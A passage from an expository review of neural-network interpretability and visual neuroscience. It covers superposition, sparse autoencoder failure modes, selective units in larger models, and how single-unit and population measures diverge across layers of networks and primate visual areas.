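For three features in two dimensions this gives 0.5, but for 4,096 features in 512 dimensions it gives 0.04. A wide layer can therefore store many more features than it has units, with little interference between any two features.

Small overlaps can still add up when many features are present at once, so a photograph with many features is a harder test of a readout than a drawing with one. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly as fast as k². Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of each activation vector can work with a width roughly proportional to k, under suitable conditions.

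### Three lamps and two units

The case of three features in two dimensions is small enough to work through completely. Shi and colleagues place the feature directions 120 degrees apart, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the same arrangement for red, green and blue. Suppose the features are the brightnesses of three coloured lamps, from 0 to 1, and the directions are

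red (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87), blue (−0.5, −0.87).

The overlap between any two colour directions is −0.5. We read each colour by projecting the hidden vector onto its direction and applying a ReLU, with no bias.

| Lamps fully on | Hidden vector | Red, green and blue readings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
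| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one lamp is on, all three readings are exact, because the projections onto the other two directions are negative and the ReLU removes them. When red and green are both on, each subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading. When all three are on, the directions cancel and every reading is zero, the same as when all the lamps are off.

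A graded test that varies one lamp at a time would miss this interference. When red rises from 0 to 1 with the other lamps off, the red reading rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line. With green fully on, the red reading stays at 0 until the red lamp reaches half brightness, then climbs to only 0.5. With green and blue both fully on, it stays at 0 throughout. The same direction has a different tuning curve in each case, so a researcher has to repeat the graded series with other features present to detect this kind of interference.

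A researcher who tested the units one at a time, looking for strong positive responses, would find a red detector and a green detector but nothing for blue. The first unit's activation is 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue, while the second unit's is 0 for red, 0.87 for green and −0.87 for blue. Using absolute values would show that the second unit responds to blue, but just as strongly to green. Rotating the axes doesn't solve this, because no two colour directions are perpendicular, so only one can lie along an axis at a time.

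Some of the interference comes from the readout and some from the layer itself. A better decoder could take the three projections before the ReLU, subtract the smallest from each and multiply the results by 2/3. For red and green together, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which become 1, 1 and 0. This recovers every brightness exactly whenever at least one lamp is off. But no decoder can distinguish white light from darkness, because the layer gives them the same activation vector.

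Linear decoders do worse. If each lamp is on or off independently, the best linear decoder explains two thirds of the variance in each colour. The three shares add up to 2, the number of units. A bound that Shi and colleagues derive implies that, whenever features vary independently, the shares of variance that linear decoders explain can't add up to more than the number of units.

Superposition also affects comparisons based on distance. A second network might store red as (1, 0), green as (−1, 0) and blue as (0, 1). Red is then 2 away from green and 1.41 away from blue, whereas in the first network every pair of colours is 1.73 apart. Liu and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, show that such differences can make two networks with identical features look less similar than two networks that share only some features.

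### Telling superposition from a rotated code

Polysemantic units can have causes other than superposition, though they are often taken as a sign of it. One such cause is a rotated code with perpendicular feature directions. In the earlier 45-degree example of such a code, a linear decoder still recovered both features exactly.

Units can also become polysemantic in a layer with enough units to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied such networks. The random starting weights can, by chance, favour the same unit for several features, and noise or a training penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep those features on that unit.

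To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs to examine both the features' directions and how well the features can be recovered in combination. If there are no more features than units and their directions are linearly independent, a linear decoder can recover all of them from any combination, apart from noise. The directions don't need to be perpendicular, because the decoder's weights can cancel the overlaps. In superposition, linear decoders are subject to the limit above, but a nonlinear decoder may recover more features than the layer has units, which would be direct evidence of superposition.

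This test is easy in a toy model but very hard in a trained network. For a layer of 512 units, the researcher would need at least 513 features that vary independently, and nobody has a complete list of a real network's features. Shi and colleagues say that researchers haven't yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition. Finding interpretable directions doesn't prove superposition either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the usual search methods can find such directions without it.

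Even establishing that a unit is polysemantic can be hard. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on the language model BERT, in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a unit. For one unit, annotators reached three confident but incompatible descriptions from three collections of text, so part of a unit's apparent variety of meanings can come from the choice of text. Annotators also found patterns in the top sentences about as often for random directions (82%) as for units (80%).

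A polysemantic unit isn't necessarily arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* notes that a unit can respond to several things and still be more selective for some of them than a random mixture of units would be.

### Searching for more directions than units

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to find curve directions, search for an overcomplete set of directions, meaning more directions than the layer has dimensions. Given an activation vector h, a sparse autoencoder computes

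z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = c + Σ zₖdₖ.

Each entry zₖ is called a latent, and dₖ is its direction. The matrix E, the directions and the two constant vectors are learned. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zₖ, which favours an accurate reconstruction that uses few latents. The directions usually have a fixed length, since otherwise the network could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

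In the lamp example, a sparse autoencoder with three latents could find all three colours if usually only one lamp is on at a time. Principal component analysis couldn't, because its directions must be perpendicular and the layer has only two such directions.

However, the objective doesn't always favour the features that generated the data. If red and green are often on together, a fourth latent for yellow can represent the pair with an activation of 1, whereas separate red and green latents need a total of 2. The penalty then favours the yellow latent, although the data contain only three independent features.

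Shi and colleagues review several related failures:

An autoencoder can split one feature among many latents. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from two clusters and found that, over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed set of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best set of two.

**Absorption.** A latent for a general feature can fail to activate when a latent for a more specific feature does. Suppose the layer has perpendicular directions for "dog" and "poodle", and every poodle activates both at strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total activation of 2 on a poodle, but a single latent along the combined direction needs only 1.41, so training may leave the dog latent inactive on poodles. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this in the language model Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for words beginning with S did not respond to "short".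 A tuning curve for such a latent could have a gap even though the layer represents the feature throughout.

A continuous property can follow a curved path through activation space, and an autoencoder may tile that path with many latents, each responding to one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found latents in Llama-3.1-8B that behaved like tuning curves. For calendar years, most of their autoencoders had some latents that preferred a decade and others that preferred a final digit. When tiling occurs, the number of latents is a poor guide to the number of features, which matters for any graded stimulus.

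Autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. According to Shi and colleagues, those in *Scaling Monosemanticity* left up to 35% of the variance unexplained in a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

A more basic concern is that good scores may not depend on finding the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders in which some parts keep their random starting values and the rest are trained. Shi and colleagues report results from a common test in which a language model uses a written description of a latent to predict when it will be active. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. On probes that used five latents, the gap was only 3–8%. Such scores are therefore weak evidence that trained autoencoders have found a network's own features, though these results don't show that they find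 nothing real.

Testing a latent with graded stimuli is a more demanding check than giving a plausible description of its top images. Gorton's curve directions, for instance, responded systematically to the orientation of drawn curves, a property that isn't part of the training objective. Absorption and tiling could still affect the shape of the response curve.

### Units and found directions in a vision network

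Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared units with several kinds of learned directions. They took the five images with the largest projections onto each direction and measured how similar those images were to one another on average. They call this average the interpretability index. Their main measure of similarity came from another image network.

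Klindt and colleagues used an earlier experiment to check whether this kind of similarity reflects human judgment. In that experiment, people saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. A simple model that picked the image most similar to the unit's top images agreed fairly well with people for early layers of ResNet-50, but less well for later ones. The researchers therefore concentrated on an early layer, with 256 units, of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

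Klindt and colleagues found directions with K-means, which sorts activation vectors into clusters and uses the centre of each as a direction. These directions had a higher average index than the units, and also scored higher than directions from a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis and two other standard methods. The result was similar with 128, 256 or 512 clusters. When they split the units into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half and ran K-means on each, the directions scored higher than the units in both halves.

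The K-means directions also made it easier to predict which new images would produce a strong response, whether Klindt and colleagues judged similarity by colour, visual structure or object class. The improvement was largest for colour, as in Fong and Vedaldi's study, and smallest for class.

The comparison may favour K-means, because it groups images with similar activation vectors and the index is higher for directions whose top images are alike. Early layers tend to give similar-looking images similar activations, so a cluster could score well without corresponding to a separate feature. Klindt and colleagues consider their results consistent with superposition, and report largely similar results for three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain. But learned directions would also score better than units if the features were perpendicular to each other and rotated relative to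 the units. The 512 clusters also don't establish that the layer holds more than 256 features, since many clusters could be combinations of the same few features.

### Selective units in larger models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that superposition alone doesn't determine whether units are selective. If it did, we might expect selective units to disappear as networks take on more features.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for units that recur in independently trained models. They gave two transformers the same inputs and correlated every hidden MLP unit in one with every hidden MLP unit in the other. They matched two units only if each unit's highest correlation was with the other, and called the matched units "Rosetta Neurons". The language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and the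 vision models from about 80 million to 5 billion.

The number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the number of units, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many units would have about 10 times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share would fall to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no consistent trend with size, so the pattern isn't simply a result of having more units to choose from.

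Dravid and colleagues also report that Rosetta Neurons become more selective in larger models, while a growing majority of other units remains less selective. They explain this with a model in which features compete for a limited number of units. The most important features get largely dedicated units, and the rest share units in ways that differ from one network to another. A unit with an unusual mixture of features is unlikely to have a close match in another network, so we should expect some link between recurrence and selectivity for that reason alone. But this doesn't explain why the matched units become more selective as models grow.

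This split makes an average over units misleading. The layer's average selectivity could fall even as its selective units become more numerous and more selective, if they also make up a smaller share of the total.

The second study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examines whether researchers need learned directions to explain what a language model does. It traces circuits, which are small sets of internal components that account for a particular behaviour. Its main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

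They estimated how much each component contributed to this preference and kept the ones that contributed most as the circuit. They then replaced the activation of every other component with its average. If the circuit is faithful, the preference should survive. They also tried replacing only the circuit's components, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete. For each kind of sentence, they chose components using 300 pairs of examples and tested the circuit on 40 new ones.

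A circuit of about 200 hidden units from the MLP layers was almost perfectly faithful and complete, and about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents. Two choices made this possible. The first was to build circuits from the hidden units themselves. Most earlier studies had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the writing matrix has mixed the hidden units together. Using the hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller, as we would expect if the activation function makes their axes special. The second choice was to estimate each unit's contribution with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when assigning credit. With the usual method, Integrated Gradients, circuits of units were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents, and RelP closed that gap.

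Individual units could also have large effects. Arora and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing a given city. Changing the activation of a single unit switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

These results are good evidence that researchers should try the hidden units before training an autoencoder, especially since using the units directly introduces no reconstruction error. But they don't show that the units are free of superposition. The agreement sentences follow a few templates, so most of the features that a polysemantic unit responds to may never appear in them. A unit that responds to plural subjects, chemical formulas and German place names would look like a plural detector in this test. Tracing circuits for many unrelated tasks would help test for superposition. If the same units appeared in many of them,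 the units could be polysemantic even though each circuit was small.

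## How trends across layers change with the measure

Whether later layers seem to detect more complex features depends on which measure a researcher plots against depth. Total information, linear decodability and the information in single units follow different rules, so their curves can have different shapes even for the same network.

### What each quantity can do

The data processing inequality implies that total information about the stimulus can't increase with depth in a feedforward network. Linear decodability still can, because a layer can transform the information so that it can be decoded with a weighted sum. A single unit can't carry more information than its whole layer, but within that limit, the information in single units can rise or fall with depth.

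A tiny network illustrates all of this. Suppose a picture has a left patch and a right patch, each equally likely to be light (1) or dark (−1). The first layer has one unit per patch, with activations x₁ and x₂. The second layer has two units, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the third layer has a single unit that adds their outputs. The feature of interest is an edge, which is present when the patches differ.

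| Quantity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total information about the picture | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Correlation between the edge and the best weighted sum | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Most information about the edge in any one unit | 0 bits | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Most information about the left patch in any one unit | 1 bit | 0.31 bits | 0 bits |

The total falls because the second layer produces (0, 0) for both pictures without an edge, and the third layer no longer distinguishes a light-to-dark edge from a dark-to-light one. The first layer already has all the information about the edge, but only in the combination of its two units, so no weighted sum of them can extract it.

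The better readout in the second layer depends on the ReLU. If a layer only takes weighted sums, any linear decoder fitted to it is also a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can't do better than a decoder fitted to the previous layer (leaving aside the effects of a penalty or limited data). But even a linear layer can change how much information single units carry, since its weights can rotate the activations, as in the 45-degree example. A unit-level curve can therefore rise or fall at a layer where nothing changes at the population level.

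DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, describe a similar change along the ventral stream. One object seen at every possible position, size and angle produces a surface of response vectors. In the retina, the surfaces for different objects are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and no flat boundary can separate them. In later areas the surfaces are flatter and further apart, so a weighted sum with a threshold can separate them. They stress that the visual system makes existing information about objects more "explicit", meaning readable with a simple weighted sum, and creates no new information.

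The data processing inequality is hard to use directly on experiments. Estimating the total information in a large layer would take far more images than anyone could show, and the inequality doesn't apply to samples of neurons. If a researcher records 100 neurons from each of two brain areas, the later sample can easily carry more information than the earlier one, because the earlier area has many unrecorded neurons. Signals in the brain also travel from later areas back to earlier ones.

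### Selectivity and tolerance in V4 and IT

Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared populations of neurons in macaque V4 and IT using natural images and scrambled versions of them. The scrambling kept many of each image's simple statistics but broke up the arrangement of its parts. The two populations encoded the natural images with similar fidelity, but the IT population was much more sensitive to the scrambling.

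This is probably because IT neurons respond to conjunctions, or particular combinations of features. A neuron that responds to any curved contour will still respond to a scrambled image, but one that responds only to a curved contour just above a patch of stripes may not. In both areas, sensitivity to scrambling was proportional to the size of a neuron's receptive field, the part of the scene that can affect its response. Rust and DiCarlo take this to mean that neurons with larger receptive fields combine more features on average.

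The IT population also distinguished objects better when their position, size or surroundings changed. Rust and DiCarlo traced this tolerance to two properties of single neurons. IT neurons' responses changed less when an object moved or changed size, and their order of preference among objects was more consistent across such changes.

IT neurons are broadly tuned, although we might expect each of them to respond to fewer images if they need more specific combinations. DiCarlo and colleagues describe one that responded strongly to about 10% of 213 pictures of objects. Those pictures had nothing obvious in common, and the neuron fired below its background rate to some of the others. They say that neurons which seem highly selective for particular objects exist but are exceptions.

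Rust and DiCarlo addressed this apparent contradiction in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness* (2012). They confirmed that IT neurons are both more selective for conjunctions and more tolerant than V4 neurons. Yet the two areas' responses to natural images were about equally sparse. The average neuron in either area fired at more than half of its highest observed rate for about 10% of the images.

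A neuron can become more selective for features and more tolerant of position without changing its sparseness, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a V4 neuron responds to a curved contour at one place in the scene, and 10% of images have one there. An IT neuron responds only when the contour and a patch of stripes appear together. If 10% of images have stripes at any given place, independently of contours, only 1% have both at one place. But if the IT neuron responds to the combination at any of ten places, the share of images with at least one match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The combination is ten times rarer than the contour at any one place, but the IT neuron responds to it at ten times as many places, so the two neurons are about equally sparse.

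Consistent with this explanation, sparser neurons in both V4 and IT tended to be more selective for conjunctions and less tolerant. A researcher who plotted only sparseness would see no change between V4 and IT, but a test with scrambled images shows a large one.

Single neurons also became more selective for conjunctions, so this is not a conflict between single-neuron and population measures. Sparseness did not reflect the change because, like the other scores that don't involve a feature, it doesn't measure what a neuron is selective for.

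A result from Zhivago and Arun complicates the cancelling account. They measured what they call relative tolerance, the correlation between a neuron's responses to eight shapes at one size and its responses to the same shapes at another. In their IT neurons, relative tolerance rose with sparseness, with a correlation of 0.55 for changes in size, 0.39 for position and 0.33 for orientation. Rust and DiCarlo, by contrast, found that sparser neurons were less tolerant.

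The definition of tolerance may explain some of the disagreement. If a neuron fires at 20 and 2 spikes per second to two shapes when they are large and at 10 and 1 when they are small, its relative tolerance is perfect, although its response has halved. The same neuron would be fairly intolerant on a score based on how much the response changes. Noise could also contribute, since a neuron that responds almost equally to all the shapes will show a weak correlation between sizes just from random variation. The balance between selectivity and tolerance therefore plausibly explains the averages for V4 and IT, but whether individual neurons trade one for the other seems to depend on the score.

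Artificial models don't necessarily balance sensitivity to conjunctions with tolerance either. *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding* describes a network in which average selectivity rises from each model area to the next, and attributes the rise to higher units becoming active only for a particular configuration of edges at a particular location. The account from V4 and IT includes the same growing sensitivity to conjunctions, but pairs it with a matching growth in tolerance. Without that growth in tolerance, we should expect selectivity to rise.

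### Position, size and pose

Moving a teapot doesn't change what it is, so a system that only has to name objects could discard their position, size and pose (viewing angle). Many people expected later visual areas to do this.

In macaques, the trend is the opposite, with every measured property, including object position, easier to read from the IT population than from earlier areas. Researchers fitted linear decoders to V4 and IT responses to 5,760 images of 64 objects from eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces. Each object appeared at a random position, size and pose on an unrelated photographic background.

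The same pattern appeared in a network model trained only to sort photographs into categories. Its top hidden layer gave the best readout on every task, including reporting an object's position and size.

This is surprising because neurons in early areas have small receptive fields and respond to exact locations. However, they respond to contours there whether they belong to the object or the background. To find a chair in front of a hedge, a decoder has to separate the chair's contours from the hedge's, which is hard to do with a weighted sum of early responses. The result applies to complex, naturalistic images. There is less reason to expect later areas to have an advantage with a lone bar on a grey screen, because there are no background contours.

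DiCarlo and colleagues explain how a population can be tolerant to an object's position and still encode that position. They treat each IT neuron as jointly tuned to an object's shape and to properties such as its position, with the population covering many combinations of the two. Suppose four neurons each prefer one combination: car on the left, car on the right, face on the left, or face on the right. A neuron's response is 1 for its preferred combination, and each mismatch in object or side halves the response.

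| Stimulus | Car-left neuron | Car-right neuron | Face-left neuron | Face-right neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Car on the right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Face on the left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Face on the right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding the responses of the two "left" neurons and subtracting those of the two "right" neurons gives 0.75 when either object is on the left and −0.75 when either object is on the right. A similar sum identifies the object, whichever side it is on. But no single neuron is a detector for a side or an object. If the four stimuli are equally common, each neuron carries only half a bit of information about position, because a response of 0.5 is equally likely whether the object is on the left or the right.

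*Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* measures a related property. A representation is factorized if changes in one property, such as an object's position, shift the activity in directions perpendicular to those for other properties. In the example, moving an object from right to left changes the four responses by an average of (0.375, −0.375, 0.375, −0.375), and swapping a face for a car changes them by an average of (0.375, 0.375, −0.375, −0.375). The dot product of these vectors is zero, so the average changes are perpendicular and would remain so if the axes were rotated.

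In existing recordings from the macaque ventral stream, the same study finds that both factorization and invariance for category and position increase across the stream. Greater invariance to a property means that the property changes the responses less. A property can therefore have a smaller effect on the population and still be easy to read, if its effect doesn't overlap with those of other properties.

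### Contrast, orientation and category in VGG-16

Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, measured simpler features across the layers of VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier. They sampled 250 units from each convolutional layer, before the ReLU, and from the final fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. They recorded each unit's activations for 1,500 photographs and estimated the mutual information between its activation and four properties of the part of the image in its receptive field:

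- luminosity, the average brightness of the pixels
- contrast, the average strength of local changes in brightness
- orientation, the angle of the most prominent edge
- corners, the angles of the two most prominent edges

The researchers sorted the activations and the feature values into 20 bins of equal width, divided their mutual information by the feature's entropy, and averaged the result over units. For orientation and corners, they kept only the 200 units and the few hundred images with the clearest edges, and left out the first two layers because their receptive fields are too small.

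Information about luminosity fell from the first layer onwards. Contrast information rose to a peak in the third convolutional layer and then dropped sharply. Orientation and corner information both peaked in the fifth layer, after which orientation information dropped sharply and corner information fell more gradually. In a network with random weights, orientation and corner information did not rise and fall in this way, and the early layers carried less information about contrast. The trends were largely the same when Muratore and colleagues measured activations after the ReLU or used other networks of the same family.

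Contrast peaks before orientation, which fits the idea of a hierarchy. But a hierarchy in which each layer only added more complex detectors wouldn't require the simpler ones to disappear.

To test whether the architecture alone causes the fall, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks with trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights after it. In these networks, contrast information in single units kept growing through the random convolutional layers. Luminosity information also stayed higher than in the fully trained network. Orientation information dropped after the fifth layer even with random weights, but not as far as in the trained network. Training therefore reduces the information single units carry about contrast, while part of the fall for orientation comes from the architecture, perhaps because receptive fields grow.

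Information about object category, by contrast, stayed low for about half of the network's depth, rose smoothly in the last convolutional layers and then jumped in the fully connected ones. Muratore and colleagues also fitted linear decoders to distinguish ten ImageNet categories using random sets of 100 units. From the middle of the network onwards, the decoders' accuracy rose along with the information in single units.

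Earlier recordings from four visual areas in rats show a similar agreement. Single neurons in later areas carried more information about object identity across changes in view, and linear decoders also distinguished pairs of objects better there. The information that single neurons carried about luminosity and contrast fell from earlier to later areas.

### Lost or spread out

Muratore and colleagues describe the late fall in contrast and orientation information as pruning, and say that the network actively discards it. Their measurements establish this only for single units. They fitted decoders only for category, so contrast could still be easy to decode from a layer whose average unit carries hardly any information about it.

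Suppose each unit in an early layer has an activation of c + u, where c is the contrast and u is an unrelated signal with the same variance. The unit's correlation with contrast is 0.71, and if both signals are normally distributed, it carries 0.5 bits about contrast. In a later layer, u has 99 times the variance of c and varies independently from unit to unit. Each unit's correlation with contrast falls to 0.1 and its information to 0.007 bits. But averaging 100 of these units raises the correlation to 0.71, and averaging 4,096 raises it to 0.99. A unit-level curve would fall almost to zero, although a decoder with access to the whole layer could still recover contrast accurately.

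The example also shows that the number of units sampled matters. A decoder limited to 100 units, like those Muratore and colleagues used for category, could miss much of what a wide layer encodes.

Results from the hybrid networks suggest that some of the contrast information was spread across units rather than lost. The random layers receive the image only through the trained layers before them, so by the data processing inequality, any contrast information in a random layer's units must already have been present in the last trained layer. Since unit-level information grew in the random layers, the last trained layer as a whole must have held more contrast information than its average unit did. Muratore and colleagues switched to random weights at several points between the third and eleventh layers, so the argument seems to apply well past the peak. It doesn't show how easily a linear decoder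 could have read the contrast, and it doesn't apply to orientation information, which also fell in the random layers.

The trends are hard to interpret partly because the feature itself changes with depth. Muratore and colleagues computed contrast separately for each unit's receptive field, which in VGG-16 covers 10 by 10 pixels in the third convolutional layer, 24 by 24 in the fifth and the whole image in the fully connected layers. The average contrast of a small patch describes one edge or texture, while the average contrast of a whole photograph is a much vaguer property. The network with random weights is a useful comparison because it has the same receptive fields, but a curve for one fixed feature, such as the contrast at the centre of the image, would be easier to interpret.

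The equally wide bins could also affect the results. If one photograph drives a unit to 20 times its usual range, nearly all the other photographs end up in one or two bins, and the unit seems to carry very little information. This would most affect units with rare, very large responses. If such units become more common with depth, the binning could account for some of the measured fall. Bins that each hold the same number of images would avoid this.

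The share of neurons tuned to orientation falls from V1 to later areas in both monkeys and rats. But the macaque scans described in the first section showed that orientation can still be decoded as far as IT, with the information spread over more and more voxels. A falling share of tuned neurons therefore doesn't establish that the later area has lost the feature.

Muratore and colleagues also measured the intrinsic dimension of the rat recordings, roughly the number of independent ways the response vectors vary. It was lowest in V1, highest in the third of the four areas, and somewhat lower in the fourth. Other researchers had found a similar rise and fall across the layers of image classifiers. Muratore and colleagues suggest that dimension grows early on because the system removes information about luminosity and contrast.

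Rotation doesn't change intrinsic dimension, so this trend is evidence that later areas do more than represent the same responses in different coordinates. It is less certain that the removal of contrast causes the growth, because with only four areas, many quantities that rise or fall across the hierarchy would correlate with it, and the final drop was small.

A direct test would fit a linear decoder for the same feature at every layer, using the same number of units each time. If the decoder's accuracy held steady while the information in single units fell, the information would have spread across more units. If both fell, the feature would have become harder to decode linearly, although a nonlinear decoder might still find it.

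### Tuning for self-motion

Unit-level trends can also depend on the activation function, even among networks that learn the same task. In *ReLU, Sparseness, and the Encoding of Optic Flow in Neural Networks*, Layton, Peng and Steinmetz (2024) trained networks to estimate a camera's movement from optic flow, the pattern of motion it creates in the image. Each input was a 15-by-15 grid of motion vectors, and the output was five numbers describing the camera's rotation and direction of travel. Four networks were convolutional and four had only fully connected layers. Within each group, one network used ReLU, one leaky ReLU, one GELU and one Mish, another smooth relative of ReLU.

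All eight networks did well on new examples from the kinds of scenes they had trained on, with average errors of at most 5.5 degrees for the direction of travel. To find each unit's preferred direction, Layton and colleagues showed the networks movements whose directions differed in steps of 11.25 degrees. They multiplied each direction by the unit's activation and added up the results.

These preferences changed with depth differently across networks. In the convolutional networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU, units in the first fully connected layer preferred a broad range of horizontal directions, and units in deeper layers increasingly preferred movement to the left or right. With GELU and Mish, the left and right clusters were already present in the first fully connected layer but didn't persist in deeper layers. A researcher who studied only the ReLU network would report that tuning becomes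 more concentrated with depth, but one who studied only the GELU network might report the reverse.

The networks without convolutions differed again. With ReLU and leaky ReLU, most units in the first layer preferred forward movement, and most in the next two preferred backward movement. The backward preference lasted to the final layers with ReLU but not with leaky ReLU. Some trends were more consistent. For example, preferences for the axis of rotation were broad in the first fully connected layer of every network and became clustered in the deeper layers of most.

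Sparseness didn't show a common trend across layers either. In the fully connected network with ReLU, it was close to 1 in every layer, largely because in all but one layer more than 94% of the units never responded to any test example. The networks with leaky ReLU had some of the lowest sparseness scores but were about as accurate as the ReLU networks on an unfamiliar scene. Across networks, sparseness explained almost none of the variation in accuracy on that scene.

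These comparisons don't isolate the activation function, because Layton and colleagues chose the best architecture and training settings separately for each network. The scores are also harder to interpret for functions that allow negative activations. A unit that responds negatively to leftward movement and not at all to anything else is scored as preferring rightward movement. Negative activations can also inflate the sparseness score, as in the 45-degree example, which may partly explain why the deep layers with GELU and Mish scored close to 1.

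### Agreement, reversal and missing controls

The table sorts these trends by whether single-unit and population measures move together.

| Feature and system | Single units | Whole population | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object category, VGG-16 | Information rises in the second half | Decoding improves in the second half | Agree |
| Object identity, rat visual cortex | Information rises | Decoding improves | Agree |
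| Scrambling of natural images, V4 to IT | Selectivity for conjunctions rises | Sensitivity to scrambling rises | Agree |
| Position and size, V4 to IT | Sensitivity falls | Decoding improves | Reverse |
| Orientation, V1 to IT | Fewer neurons are tuned | Still decodable, with varying accuracy | Differ |
| Contrast and orientation, VGG-16 | Information rises, then falls | No decoder fitted | Unknown |
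| Direction of self-motion, optic-flow networks | Depends on the network | No decoder fitted by layer | Unknown |

The measures agree best on the features that a system needs to recognise objects. The earlier comparison of single filters with combinations in AlexNet fits this pattern, since both generally improved with depth for everything except colours. The measures give different results for position, size and orientation, which a system can keep without giving them dedicated units. However, the reversal for position and size comes from separate experiments with different images, and would be more convincing if researchers found it by applying both measures to the same neurons.

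Neither Muratore and colleagues nor Layton and colleagues report a rotation control for their unit-level curves. Such a control could change how we interpret even the trends that the measures share. If category information rose just as steeply along random directions in VGG-16, the rise would reflect better separation of the categories in the layer as a whole rather than a special property of the units.

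In the last layer, a rotation would lower the information in each unit, because training assigns each unit to one class and the rotation would mix the classes. These curves don't show how many layers back from the output the native units keep their advantage over rotated ones. Computing the same scores after a few random rotations at each layer would show this.
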